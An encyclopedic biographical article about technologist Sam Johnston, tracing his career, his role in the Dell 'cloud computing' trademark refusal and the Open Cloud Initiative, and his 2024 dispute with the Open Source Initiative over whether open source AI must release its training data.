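# Sam Johnston: from defining cloud computing to disputing the definition of open source AI

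## Johnston's career and the terms behind the disputes

Sam Johnston is an Australian technology executive and computer scientist who has spent much of his public life arguing over what technical terms should mean. In 2008 he exposed the computer maker Dell's attempt to trademark "cloud computing", and he later founded the Open Cloud Initiative, a non-profit, to define "open cloud". In 2024 he became a sharp critic of the definition of open source artificial intelligence issued by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. In 2025 he convened the Open Source Alliance to challenge how open source is governed.

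Johnston argues about the definition of open source AI partly from experience, because he has watched companies compete to own a new word before. He also has a stake in the outcome. He sits on the board of a laboratory that builds open source AI software, and the value of the "open source" label depends on who else may use it.

### Career

Most of the public information about Johnston's career comes from short biographies on conference websites, which he probably supplied himself. Open World Forum's *Sam Johnston* (2011), the speaker page of a Paris conference on open source, shares whole sentences with CircleID's *Sam Johnston*, a profile on an internet industry site that opens with a disclaimer in the first person. Among more recent pages, FOSDEM's *Sam Johnston* (2025), from a yearly meeting of open source developers in Brussels, has almost the same wording as SoCal Linux Expo's *Sam Johnston*,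 from a similar event in California. Such biographies are decent evidence for job titles, since former colleagues could easily contradict a false one, but poor evidence for how well the jobs went.

Johnston earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. According to the fullest account by a journalist, *CSC Australia lures Google, Citrix, Telstra veteran home* (Yoo, 2015), he graduated in the mid-1990s and took his first job as a software engineer at Telstra, the Australian telephone company. He later earned an executive MBA, specialising in finance. In February 2025, according to FOSDEM, he was studying for a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning.

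According to the conference biographies, Johnston founded start-ups in Australia, France and Ireland and served as their chief technology officer. Yoo names two companies. Australian Online Solutions was a Sydney consulting firm whose clients included the newspaper groups Fairfax and News Corp. Revevol, which Johnston co-founded in Paris, sold and installed Google's office software for businesses. Neither account names the Irish start-up. Johnston also worked in Ireland for Citrix, a US software company, as an escalation engineer, handling faults that ordinary support staff could not fix. The sources date that job only to before 2010.

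His biographies also mention a very early cloud deployment for a European company, begun in 2006 with 35,000 users. They do not name the customer, but it was probably Valeo, a French maker of car parts. In *Building the intrapreneurial machine*, Revevol takes credit for bringing Valeo to Google in 2007, and Google (2009) announced the move of Valeo's 30,000 connected employees to its online software. The dates and head counts do not quite agree, as one might expect of a project that went from trial to contract to gradual rollout. If the customer was Valeo, Johnston was helping a large company move its office work online before most businesses had heard the phrase "cloud computing".

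He joined Google in Switzerland in 2010, according to Open World Forum's *Sam Johnston*, an earlier speaker page written while he still worked there. He was a technical program manager in Site Reliability Engineering, the department that keeps Google's services running, and he managed the company's global tape backup programme. Copies on tape survive a software error that wipes every disk at once. According to Connolly's *Sam Johnston named CSC CTO*, he also worked on servers, robotics and data centres and was Google's lead on cloud standards. Yoo says he stayed two years, but that must be rounded up, since by September 2011 he was at Equinix, a company that runs data centres and rents space in them to other firms.

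He was director of cloud and IT services for Europe at Equinix, and independent sources support this. The programme theCUBE interviewed him under that title at a Hewlett-Packard event in Frankfurt in 2012, where he talked about companies that combine their own machines with rented ones. Barwick places the Equinix job in London in a report on his next move.

In July 2015, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), a US information technology contractor with 80,000 staff, made Johnston its chief technology officer for Australia and New Zealand. Yoo, Connolly and Barwick all covered the appointment using statements from CSC executives, so the press reports are much stronger evidence for this job than for his earlier ones. Their details about his time at Google came from CSC, which presumably got them from Johnston. In a blog post that Yoo quotes, Johnston described the change as a move from providing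 computing services to "the consumption and application of information technology". *CSC celebrates opening of Sydney Innovation Center hub* (IT Brief Australia, November 2016) describes him as the head of a new group of seven technologists in the region, though it misspells his name as "Johnson".

The dated record then has a gap of almost five years. CSC merged with the services business of Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2017 to form DXC Technology, and Johnston's later biographies list DXC but not CSC as an employer. He most likely kept his post through the merger. Seelan Nayagam, Johnston's superior at CSC, headed Australia and New Zealand for both companies. DXC also ran technology centres in the United States, Britain, Bulgaria, India and the Philippines, which fits a remark in Startup Daily's *Singapore venture studio Acumino acquires Melbourne startup Speakeasy* (2021) that Johnston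 had built a global network of innovation centres before he left Melbourne for Singapore. But the article does not name the employer, and the date he left DXC is unknown.

By August 2021 Johnston was running Acumino, a Singapore venture studio, or company that creates and develops new businesses in-house. Acumino had just bought the software of Speakeasy, a Melbourne start-up that sold virtual corporate boxes for watching live events online. His own website later carried the announcement *Acumino, Negative, and Founder Sam Johnston Achieve Finalist Status*, about the 2023 Tech Trailblazers Awards, where he was in contention for an executive's prize. The FOSDEM biography lists that prize among his honours, but it is unclear whether he won it or was only a finalist.

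### Kwaai and pAI-OS

Johnston's present work on AI centres on Kwaai, a US non-profit laboratory. Its founder, Reza Rassool, was previously chief technology officer of the media software company RealNetworks, according to SoCal Linux Expo's *Reza Rassool*. Volunteers do most of the work, and Kwaai's *Building Decentralized AI Infrastructure*, a set of slides from 2025 or later, lists more than 900 members. Johnston is a board member and, according to his biographies, leads the development of its best-known project, the Personal Artificial Intelligence Operating System, or pAI-OS. His own posts show that he was speaking for the project by November 2024, but there is no independent confirmation that he leads it. Data Science Central's *Interview with Kwaai’s Toby Morning and Karsten Wade*, a long conversation about pAI-OS with two other members, does not mention him.

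pAI-OS is meant to let people run their own AI assistants. A commercial chatbot runs on a company's computers, so the company receives whatever the user reveals. A pAI-OS assistant would run on the user's own machine, where it would read the user's files and store the results. Morning and Wade told Data Science Central that users would be able to choose their AI models and process their data without an outside cloud service.

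The name pAI-OS is a little misleading, because the software runs on top of Windows or Linux rather than replacing them. ProjectVRM, a blog about giving customers more control over their dealings with companies, compares it to a kernel (the core of an operating system) to which the owner adds abilities one at a time. The simplest example is memory, which would let an assistant collect a person's own records and find things in them. A more ambitious ability would change how people agree to privacy terms online. Today a website presents its terms in a cookie banner and the visitor clicks "accept". With pAI-OS, as ProjectVRM describes it, the visitor's assistant would present the visitor's privacy terms, the site would agree or refuse, and the assistant would record the answer. The blogger holds a voluntary post at Kwaai and is writing about what such a system could do, so none of this is a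 report of working software.

The pAI-OS code was modest. Its page on the software-sharing site GitHub shows a main program last changed on 6 November 2024, with ten "stars", which users give to bookmark a project or show interest, and an app store with none. A smaller tool on the page fetches the right version of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. Many of the models people run with llama.cpp come without training data, so they are not open source by Johnston's standard. He objects to the label, not to using such models, and he knows their practical value. Kwaai's slides show the project under a new name, πOS, with another engineer presenting the development work.

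### The terms

**Cloud computing** is computing power, storage and software that a provider supplies over the internet from its own data centres. Gmail, for example, stores messages on Google's machines, so a person who loses a laptop can still read their email on another one. Before such services, a company that wanted email bought a server and paid someone to look after it. A private cloud uses the same techniques on a network that an organisation runs for itself. In his 2012 interview with theCUBE, Johnston looked forward to moving running systems between a private cloud and a public provider such as Amazon.

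**Open source** software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Computers usually run a translated version of this text that people can barely read. Anyone can download the source code of the Firefox web browser, check what information the browser sends out, and build a changed version. Buyers of Microsoft Word get only the translated version, so they have to rely on what Microsoft says about the program.

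Those permissions are the **four freedoms**, which open source inherited from the older free software movement. Suppose a school keeps its marks in an open source program. It may install the program on every computer without asking (use). A teacher who suspects that the program rounds marks wrongly may read the code to find out (study), correct the fault (modify), and pass the corrected version to another school (share). Checking and correcting the rounding are practical only with the source code, so permission without the code is worth much less than it seems.

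The **Open Source Definition** (OSD), first published in 1998, turns these ideas into ten criteria for judging a software licence, the legal text that sets out what a user may do. One criterion forbids a licence from excluding any field of activity. A photo editor that is free "for non-commercial use only" therefore fails, even if its code is public, because a wedding photographer could not use it at work. Another criterion requires the code to be in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes, so a publisher cannot release deliberately scrambled code instead. Hardly anyone disputes what the preferred form is for ordinary software.

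The **Open Source Initiative** (OSI) maintains the OSD and approves licences under it. pAI-OS uses the MIT licence, a short, permissive text that the OSI approved long ago, so a company lawyer who finds it in a new program already knows what it allows. The OSI's *2023 in review* describes a working group on licence review and a project to build a registry of approved licences. When the Open Source Initiative (2026) appointed Duane O'Brien as executive director in April 2026, it described itself as "globally recognized as the steward" of the definition. The OSI holds no trademark in the words "open source" and cannot forbid anyone to use them, so its authority depends on programmers, companies and governments continuing to accept its judgement.

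An AI model has parts for which the OSD did not provide. **Weights** are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. A toy model that estimates the price of a flat might have only two:

price = 4,000 × floor area in square metres + 15,000 × number of bedrooms

For a flat of 80 square metres with two bedrooms, the formula gives 320,000 + 30,000, or 350,000. A program set the weights, 4,000 and 15,000, by starting with arbitrary values, comparing its estimates with real sales, and adjusting the two numbers until the errors were as small as it could make them. A large language model works out which word is likely to come next in a similar way, but it has billions of weights, and no one can tell what any single weight is for by looking at it.

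**Training data** is the material a model learns from, here the list of past sales. An estate agent who has only the two weights can price any flat in town, and can even modify the model, for instance by raising both weights by five per cent when the market goes up. But without the list, the agent cannot find out whether it left out the poorer districts, or remove false entries and retrain the model from scratch.

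People disagree about what must be released for an AI model to count as open source. One view is that the weights are the natural thing to release, since people usually adapt existing models by adjusting their weights rather than start afresh. Another is that the data serves as the source code and the weights are more like the finished program. Johnston takes the second view, and in November 2024 he posted a statement that called data "the 'source' of AI systems". Anyone may download and use the weights of an "open weight" model, but Johnston does not consider the model open source if the training data is missing. In December 2024 he wrote that Llama, Meta's family of models, was open weight rather than open source, and that this was Meta's own description.

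## Defining cloud computing and open cloud, 2008 to 2011

In the summer of 2008, Johnston had his first well-known dispute over a technical term, about whether one company could own it. He then argued about what "cloud computing" should cover, and later wrote his own definition of "open cloud".

### Dell's trademark

A trademark is a name or sign that tells buyers which company a product comes from, so a company cannot register the ordinary name of a thing. A baker, for example, may register "Hovis" but not "bread". Dell applied to register "cloud computing" in the United States on 23 March 2007, around the time it launched a product called the Cloud Computing Solution (Patrizio, 2008, *Dell's Trademark for 'Cloud Computing' Raises Ire*). Data Center Knowledge noticed that Dell also owned the web address cloudcomputing.com, which dated from February 2007.

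OakLeaf Blog's *Dell Attempts to Purloin "Cloud Computing" Trademark* (2008) reproduces the list of services in Dell's application, which consists of designing and customising hardware and networks for very large data centres and giving advice about them. The application therefore covered building the infrastructure behind cloud services, but not renting out computing power over the internet, as Amazon did.

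The US Patent and Trademark Office published the application in March 2008 so that anyone could oppose it, but no one did. In July, the office issued a notice of allowance, the final step before registration (Ferguson, 2008, *Dell Cloud Computing Trademark Rejected*). Dell then had six months to show that it was using the name in business.

Johnston, who was living in Paris, noticed the letters "TM" after "Cloud Computing" in a Dell press release. He looked up the trademark office's records and posted what he found to a Google discussion group. By 1 August the trade press had reported the story. Dell's spokesman, Jess Blackburn, told Patrizio that the term "was not a common one" when the company applied, and that registration "would not give Dell the exclusive use of it". Dell could only stop others from using the words for offerings like its own.

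NetCentric, a telecommunications firm that later closed, had applied to trademark the same words in 1997, before Dell. It almost certainly never received the trademark, although Patrizio reported that it had and that the trademark had expired. In Pinsent Masons' *Turbulence hits Dell's cloud computing trade mark*, the trademark lawyer Lindsey Wrenn said that NetCentric's application "was abandoned", and Collins, in *Test your cloud knowledge*, gives the application number and dates the abandonment to April 1999.

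Lawyers disagreed about how much harm Dell's trademark could have done. Wrenn thought Dell could have enforced it only in a narrow field, and that anyone could still have used the words descriptively. Mike Lynd, a partner at the trademark attorneys Marks & Clerk, said in SCL's *Not Every Cloud* that the trademark would have given Dell "a monopoly over a term clearly in descriptive use". Wrenn's reading fits the list of services better. But IBM and Hewlett-Packard were also selling hardware for cloud data centres, and a company with even a narrow right can send a threatening letter. Two years earlier, the publisher CMP Media had sent one to an Irish trade show over the phrase "Web 2.0", and backed down only after an online outcry.

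On 5 August the office cancelled its notice of allowance and sent the application back to an examiner, who refused it on 12 August. The examiner found the phrase "merely descriptive" because it named a feature of what Dell was selling. A descriptive phrase can still become a trademark if the public comes to connect it with one firm. The examiner also thought the phrase was probably generic, the common name for a kind of service. This was a more serious objection, because a generic name can never identify a single seller. iTnews' *Dell 'Cloud Computing' trademark rejected* credits Johnston with finding the refusal on the office's website. The decision was "non-final", so Dell could still have answered with evidence. Azrights' *Dell Denied Trademark for Cloud Computing* (2008) reported that Dell maintained the term had been "not quite as pervasive" when it announced its product.

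Johnston later wrote that he had "derailed" the attempt. The office gave no reason for its reversal, and two lawyers in Patrizio (2008), *PTO Rains on Dell's 'Cloud Computing' Trademark*, offered different explanations. Frank Duffin, a trademark attorney, listed routine possibilities, such as a late objection or a fault in the paperwork. Jessica Litman, a law professor at the University of Michigan, suspected the media coverage. The timing favours Litman's explanation, because the application had passed every check for sixteen months and the office reversed itself within days of the first news reports. Johnston's contribution was publicity, since he had brought no legal case and, like everyone else, had missed the deadline for objecting.

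### Private cloud and Wikipedia

Dell's defeat left the meaning of the term unsettled. Wikipedia was one place people looked it up, and Johnston had rewritten its cloud computing article in 2008. A post listed on his CircleID profile mentions his 500th edit to the article, an average of one every eight hours, and calls it "one of the main authoritative sources on the topic".

By March 2009 he was using the article to resist the phrase "private cloud". He explained why in CircleID's *Cloud Computing Types*, a blog post that compares computing with electricity. A factory with its own generator has to buy it, maintain it and make it big enough for the busiest hour of the year, while a factory on the grid pays for what it uses and shares the cost of spare capacity with thousands of other customers. The grid replaced private generators quickly, and Johnston expected cloud computing to replace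 private servers in the same way. Because a company with a private cloud still has to buy and maintain machines and plan for peak demand, he thought it missed most of the cloud's benefits and that the name "borders on deceptive advertising".

Johnston thought most large companies would run a mixture of their own and rented systems for five to ten years. As a compromise, he was happy to call this a "hybrid cloud", because vendors who used the term were not claiming to offer a replacement for cloud computing itself.

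The comparison with electricity is weakest on privacy, because companies care who holds their customer records but not which power station supplies their current. George Ou, a security specialist who had worked for the technology publisher CNET, raised this objection in the comments, asking who would explain to the auditors and write to the customers if a provider lost the data or let a thief in. Johnston replied that most businesses need their data to be correct and available more than they need it to be secret. A stockbroker's order for 10,000 shares, for example, must not turn into an order for 1,000. He added that cloud systems were usually more secure than traditional ones, and that banks and some government bodies could pay for specialist providers so that everyone else did not have to.

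Ou disagreed. He cited a card processor that he said a security breach had put out of business, and a breach at one of CNET's contractors that had exposed the details of every current and past employee, including his own. He also disputed the claim about availability, arguing that customers cannot reach a cloud service when their internet connection fails, and that even with a connection their data might arrive a hundred times more slowly than from a server in the building. Johnston did not reply to that last comment. Neither man gave figures on how often cloud and private systems failed, so Johnston's claim about security rested on his professional judgement. Ou drew the more cautious conclusion, that public clouds suited small firms better than firms with their own computing staff.

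On Wikipedia, Johnston treated private cloud as a "fringe theory", the site's term for an idea with so little support in reliable sources that an article should not present it as an equal alternative. His evidence was that far more had been written about cloud computing in the ordinary sense, but a new phrase will always have less written about it than an old one. Data Center Dialog's *Are Internal Clouds Bogus* (2009) quotes a writer at the trade magazine InformationWeek who also saw no sense in private clouds. Still, the idea was disputed rather than fringe, since Johnston's own text for Wikipedia cited an analyst who in 2008 had predicted that private clouds would be the future of corporate computing.

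Another editor, a newcomer, wanted to widen the article's definition to include private clouds. According to Johnston, whose account is the only one, this editor first toned down references to open source software and later tried to make "network computing", a phrase associated with the software company Oracle, a synonym for cloud computing. When other editors pressed for an explanation, they learned that the newcomer was a senior software architect at Oracle. Johnston said he was assuming good faith, though it bothered him that the edits came during business hours. He eventually wrote a passage on private clouds for the article, which described the term as a neologism used by "some vendors" and was mostly criticism.

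Johnston also had commercial interests in the subject. He had co-founded Revevol, the Google reseller, and had advised European businesses on moving to the cloud. A company that built a private cloud was less likely to need either service. In May 2009 he wrote that his conference and standards work was self-funded and not "directly related to any product or service I provide", but he was not talking about Wikipedia. His position raised the same kind of question as the Oracle editor's. He was more open about it, since he discussed his edits under his own name on an industry website and mentioned his dealings with early customers. But this did not by itself make him neutral, and he had much more influence over the article than the newcomer did.

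The case for private cloud soon came from larger customers. In a June 2009 message that Flores quoted in a discussion group, Doug Tidwell of IBM said that he respected Johnston's opinion but could not see what was wrong with the idea. With a private cloud, none of his data went outside his firewall, the barrier between a company's network and the internet. He called that a "huge" difference and said the US Department of Defense was particularly strict about it. IBM sold private clouds, so Tidwell was not neutral either, but the requirement he described was real.

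The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sided with Tidwell. In September 2011 Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, set out five characteristics of a cloud:

- customers can get computing power on demand, without asking a person
- they can reach it over a network from ordinary devices
- many customers share one pool of machines
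- capacity grows and shrinks quickly
- the system meters what each customer uses

Johnston had relied on most sources equating "cloud" with "internet". NIST's definition required only a network, which could be a company's own, and listed private cloud as one of four ways to run a cloud, alongside public, community and hybrid. Because a private cloud serves a single company, NIST counted the company's departments as the customers sharing the pool of machines.

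Johnston lost the argument over the word, but NIST's definition addressed part of his complaint. He had objected to vendors who sold virtualisation, which makes one computer behave like several, as if it were a cloud. A company that only virtualised its computers would fail NIST's test, because its departments could not obtain capacity on their own or see how much they had used. By 2012 Johnston was using the term "private cloud" himself, in an interview with theCUBE.

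### The open letter

Johnston was just as concerned about what the industry calls lock-in, a problem with public clouds. A business that keeps ten years of invoices with an online provider may be unable to export them, or may be able to export them only in a format no other provider can read. It then has to stay even if the provider raises its prices.

In March 2009 a group of large companies was secretly drafting the Open Cloud Manifesto. On 26 March Microsoft complained publicly that it had been asked to sign the text without changes. Within hours Johnston opened a rival document on a public wiki, a website that anyone could edit, according to his announcement in Cohen (2009), *Announcing the Cloud Computing Manifesto*. He began it with three principles suggested by Microsoft: an open process, balanced representation, and room for the rules to develop as the market matured. Reuven Cohen,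 who ran the software company Enomaly and was helping to write the original, called the timing "rather suspect" in Cohen (2009), *Introducing the Open Cloud Manifesto*. Johnston demanded in reply to know who was in the "secret consortium". The two agreed the same day to combine the best of both texts. IBM launched the original manifesto with support from Cisco, HP and SAP among others, according to Silicon UK (2011), but Amazon and Microsoft stayed out.

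On 7 April, Johnston (2009) proposed a definition of open cloud in *An open letter to the community regarding "Open Cloud"*. A provider would have to offer open interfaces, meaning published commands through which other programs can use the service, and open formats, meaning file types that any program can read. Open source code and open data, such as the public data sets that Amazon hosted, were optional. Making source code optional makes sense for a service that runs on someone else's machines, because customers who can take their data, such as invoices, to another provider can leave without seeing the code.

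Johnston wanted to protect the phrase "Open Cloud" with a certification mark, like the British Kitemark for safe products or the Fairtrade symbol on coffee. The trademark that Dell had sought would have identified a service as coming only from Dell. The owner of a certification mark, by contrast, publishes a standard, must let any company that meets it use the mark, and does not sell its own goods under it, so Dell itself could have advertised an "Open Cloud" service if it had met the conditions. Johnston promised to hand over the mark and the related web addresses to a non-profit modelled on the OSI.

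The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had already tried to register "open source" as a trademark and failed. Its *Open Source Certification* (2007) reproduces a June 1999 statement by its president, Eric Raymond, who said that the OSI had let its application lapse and that there was "virtually no chance" of registering the phrase because it was too descriptive. The OSI turned to a mark containing its own name, "OSI Certified", and relied on market pressure to protect the words "open source". "Open cloud" is similarly descriptive, and descriptiveness was the first of the two grounds on which the trademark office had refused Dell. Johnston, whose application was pending, seems to have seen the danger. He wrote that even if the office rejected it, "by drawing attention to this critical issue now we may have already won". The outcome of the application is unknown.

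In his next quarrel, both sides agreed that someone should hold a trademark but disagreed about who. In May 2009 Johnston was organising the Paris edition of CloudCamp, a series of informal conferences, and planned to register the CloudCamp name and give it to a non-profit. He then discovered that Cohen's company had already applied for the trademark. In Johnston (2009), *Enomaly, Inc. owns CloudCamp™*, he accused Cohen of preparing to profit from other people's work. Cohen replied that he had helped to found CloudCamp, had spent thousands of dollars on it, and wanted the trademark to prevent misuse. Sam Charrington, another organiser, called the attack hypocritical because Johnston had meant to do the same thing. Alex Esterkin, a participant, added that a cloud standards group Johnston helped to run was itself "very far from transparent". Within days Cohen publicly promised to transfer the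 name to a CloudCamp organisation. Charrington insisted that this had always been the plan, so it is hard to say how much Johnston achieved beyond getting a public promise.

### The Open Cloud Initiative

The non-profit mentioned in the open letter, the Open Cloud Initiative (OCI), launched more than two years later, on 26 July 2011, at OSCON, an open source conference in Portland, Oregon. Johnston was its president. ITPro's *New organisation set to drive open cloud standards* attributes the delay to the slow legal process of setting up a charity in California and to Johnston's move from Google to Equinix. According to the announcement carried by GSA, *Open Cloud Initiative Launches to Drive Open Standards in Cloud Computing* (2011), the OCI aimed to define "open cloud" "by way of community consensus" and then apply the definition to actual services. Anyone could comment on the draft principles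 for 30 days.

The principles kept the two compulsory parts of the 2009 letter. A service had to store all of a user's data in open standard formats and make all its functions available through open standard interfaces. Johnston needed both, because a readable file is no use to someone who cannot get at it, and neither is a file that anyone can fetch and no one can read. Most of the remaining text, which ICCLab's *In Quest of the "Open Cloud" (updated)* reprints, defines an open standard:

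- anyone can read and reuse the full documentation free of charge
- patent holders give up royalties for good
- the owner of any trademark on the standard's name uses it only to check compliance, and treats everyone alike
- several independent programs implement the standard and work with one another, and at least one of them is open source

The last condition was stricter than the 2009 letter, which had left open source optional. Customers would always have a program they could run themselves if their provider closed or raised its prices. The provider's own software could stay secret. Johnston told ITPro that Google Docs would probably qualify if it released documents in formats such as HTML or PDF through an open interface. InfoQ's *The Open Cloud Initiative Promotes Open Cloud Computing* (2011) reported that some critics thought the approach gave too little weight to open source, though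 its writer suspected that this might be necessary to attract the big providers.

The OCI began with ten unpaid directors, no members, a page of principles and a plan to award a logo. Its well-connected board included Sam Ramji, who had led Microsoft's open source work, Noirin Plunkett of the Apache Software Foundation, and Rick Clark, an engineer at Cisco and chief architect of OpenStack, according to LinuxInsider's *New Initiative Aims to Stamp Out Cloud Lock-In* (2011). The OCI's most obvious competitor for attention was OpenStack, a year-old project to build a complete open source cloud system, which had working code from the hosting company Rackspace and the backing of about 75 companies.

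Reactions to the OCI were mixed. Webmink's *The Open Cloud Initiative* (2011) suggested that the OCI could steer cloud computing "just as the Open Source Initiative did" for software. Greg Potter, an analyst at the research firm In-Stat, told LinuxInsider that he did not expect it to have much impact. When a reader of LWN's *The Open Cloud Initiative launches* (2011) asked whether any large software company supported it, Johnston replied that the OCI saw the lack of vendor influence as "a feature, not a bug". His concern for independence was reasonable, since he had just seen vendors write a manifesto in private, and he said in Network Computing's *OCI Offers 'Happy Medium' For Cloud Customers, Vendors* (2011) that he was trying to avoid another vendor-driven body. But only providers could put the principles into practice, and the OCI could not make them do so.

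A year later, "open cloud" still had no agreed meaning. ICCLab, a cloud research group in Zurich, collected more than a dozen definitions in 2012 and found itself "only little" the wiser. Red Hat required open source code and an independent community to govern it, while the OCI's principles did not cover governance. Red Hat sold open source software, so the stricter definition also suited its business. But in August 2012 Imad Sousou, the head of Intel's Open Source Technology Center, gave two requirements for an open cloud that match the OCI's almost word for word.

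Johnston presented the OCI to a Zurich technology group around September 2012, and the OCI's public activity seems to have stopped soon afterwards. It is not clear when the organisation closed or whether it ever awarded its logo to any service.

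## His case against the OSI's definition of open source AI, 2024

Johnston had modelled the Open Cloud Initiative on the Open Source Initiative (OSI). By the autumn of 2024 he was one of the OSI's most vocal critics, because its new definition of open source AI would let developers withhold some of their training data.

### What the definition requires

The OSI released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. A developer who wants to call a model open source must publish its weights, the code that prepared the training data and the code that trained the model. The developer must also publish the training data, but only as far as the law allows. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, divides data into four classes:

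- open data, which anyone may copy and pass on: the developer must share it
- public data, which anyone can inspect but not necessarily redistribute: the developer must say where to find it
- obtainable data, such as a photo library that charges a fee: the developer must say where to get it
- unshareable data, such as medical records: the developer must describe in detail what it contains and how it was collected

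The information must let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. For example, a hospital could not get another hospital's scans, but it could learn how to assemble a matching set from its own patients.

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on existing models. Five passed, including Google's T5 and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Llama 2 from Meta, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI failed.

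### How Johnston entered the debate

In late September 2024 Johnston posted *The Missing Third Leg* on the OSI's public forum, signing it "Sam" and mentioning his work on pAI-OS for Kwaai. He had transcribed all 18 of the OSI's online meetings about the definition and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. The analysis identified objections about training data from the first meeting onwards. But Johnston had prompted the model to look for bias and predetermined positions, so its output is weak evidence of either.

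He wrote that people had asked him to contribute less and that he planned to comply. He returned on 9 October with *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* and followed it the next day with *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*.

His best-known attack, "The OSI lacks competence to define open source AI", appeared on his blog on 15 October. Gall (2024) writes in *The Open Source AI Definition* that Johnston accused the OSI of forcing through a redefinition of open source "that everybody else hates". Tesio copied two passages into a mailing-list message named after the essay, *The OSI lacks competence to define Open Source AI*. One was a comment by Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition. He called the new definition "less than Open Source" and said that training data was source code. The other was a forum post, which Tesio said the OSI had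 censored, arguing that people who could not build AI should not define open source AI.

The charge of incompetence was the weakest part of Johnston's case. He had supported it by asking an AI whether the OSI's board members had expertise in the subject. In rettichschnidi's *The OSI lacks competence to define Open Source AI*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, a reader tried the same thing and got a milder answer, that the board drew on outside experts. Johnston replied that the OSI used the word "experts" very loosely, since its consultation treated everyone as an expert in their own "lived experience". But the consultation also included people who had built models, such as Stella Biderman and Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI, who sat on the working group that examined Pythia.

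### Data as source code

His main argument was stronger, and it rested on the Open Source Definition's requirement that source code be in the form a programmer would prefer to change. Johnston held that for a model, this form is the training data. Someone who has only the weights can use and share the model, but loses much of the freedom to study and modify it.

His example was Whisper, the OpenAI model he had used to transcribe the meetings. OpenAI released its code and weights under the MIT licence, but the only training data Johnston found was a list of links and a file of subtitles from a television show. An academic who replied to him explained that if researchers change Whisper's training method, train it on different recordings and get better results, nobody can tell which change was responsible without the original recordings.

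Johnston called Whisper exactly the kind of model that the OSI wanted to certify. He was probably wrong, because version 1.0 of the definition requires the code that prepared the data, and by his own account OpenAI had also withheld that code.

The OSI replied that nobody programs a model in the ordinary sense, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use its training data. This is often true. A developer can make Whisper better at transcribing Glaswegian speech by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished weights a little further on recordings from Glasgow. Johnston answered that the freedom to modify must cover every change, not only those possible through fine-tuning. A developer who wants to remove recordings that the speakers never agreed to needs the original collection. A reply to the OSI's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), probably by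 Johnston, also argues that nobody can remove non-public data from a dataset they do not have.

The OSI's position was less clear-cut than its reply. Its chair, Tracy Hinds, told Gall that the preferred form for changing a model included "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute". But a developer's need for the data doesn't depend on whether sharing it is legal, so the exception rests on practicality. The OSI argued that without the exception, open source AI would shrink to a tiny niche and disappear from fields such as medicine.

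The Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums* compared the exception with one that programmers already accept. The text editor Emacs counts as open source even on a Mac, where it depends on Apple's proprietary code. Similarly, a developer who could not share X-rays of bone cancer could publish the method, the code and an anonymised sample, and others could train a similar model on their own X-rays. Johnston objected that users can still run Emacs and check its behaviour on a Mac, whereas training data shapes everything a model produces. His argument is stronger, because Apple's code stays outside Emacs, while a hospital that substitutes its own X-rays gets a different model and cannot measure the difference without the originals.

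The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the four freedoms, had another answer to the medical example. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reports that the foundation accepted there could be moral reasons to keep patients' data private. It would call the resulting model non-free, but using it to diagnose disease could still be "ethically excusable".

### Lawsuits and the status of weights

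Johnston also warned that users of a model could be sued even if it met the OSI's definition. The draft allowed developers to train on data they had paid for, such as stock photographs. He expected the owners of such collections to sue, as the New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, demanding the destruction of models trained on its articles. Johnston rejected some people's hope that converting a text into numbers would remove its copyright, pointing out that a photograph is still protected even though a digital camera turns it into numbers.

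His example shows a risk to companies that train models more clearly than a risk to those who download them. Still, an order to destroy a model would be serious for a business that had built a product on it.

Johnston also worried about a footnote in the draft that took no position on whether weights needed a licence, or whether anyone could legally control them after publication. Many open source licences rely on copyright to require people to share their improvements, a technique called copyleft. If copyright does not cover weights, such a licence may have no force. He thought it reckless to publish a standard before settling this.

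The OSI answered that only the courts could settle it, and that in the meantime developers had to state explicitly that their weights were freely available to all. That deals sensibly with the developer's own rights, whatever they turn out to be. But a developer cannot give away the rights of a photographer whose pictures went into the training data, so the risk of a lawsuit remains.

### The deadline and the vote

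Johnston believed that the OSI was leaving such questions open because it wanted to announce the definition at All Things Open, a conference in North Carolina, on 28 October. He suggested a long trial period instead. The OSI says it had first planned to finish in 2025, but the organisations it consulted thought this too slow, partly because they feared that European regulators would write their own definition. The board then set a deadline of October 2024.

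The OSI was under pressure to define open source AI quickly because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for it. But the OSI later admitted that the pace had "occasionally hindered consensus building" and recommended a longer timetable for similar projects.

He also accused the OSI of ignoring a February 2024 vote in which members of four working groups chose the parts of a model people needed to use, study, modify and share it. The OSI placed training datasets in the category "maybe required", below "likely required". Johnston said that a fair count would have made the data compulsory, and that some voters could cancel other people's votes. The OSI acknowledged that the group examining Llama 2, which included two Meta employees, could cast negative votes when the others could not, but said that a recount without them gave the same result. The OSI had also drawn the line between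 the two categories arbitrarily, so the vote could not really settle the question for either side.

Carlo Piana, then the OSI's chair, defended the process on release day as "thorough, inclusive and fair", according to BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). Johnston had come to see it as "corporate capture" by sponsors such as Google and Cisco. Llama 2 and Phi-2 failed to meet the definition, which suggests that large technology companies did not simply get what they wanted, though a requirement to release all the training data would have suited them even less.

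### Open washing

In his October essay, Johnston predicted that a weak definition would let "opaque open-washed offerings from commercial vendors" crowd out more open projects. If a company can get the label without releasing its data, it has less reason to release it. Shuji Sado, who had promoted open source in Japan since 1998 and later endorsed the OSAID, shared part of this concern. Japan's National Institute of Informatics was publishing its datasets, and Sado thought it unfair for models built on them to carry the same label as models whose developers disclosed only the minimum.

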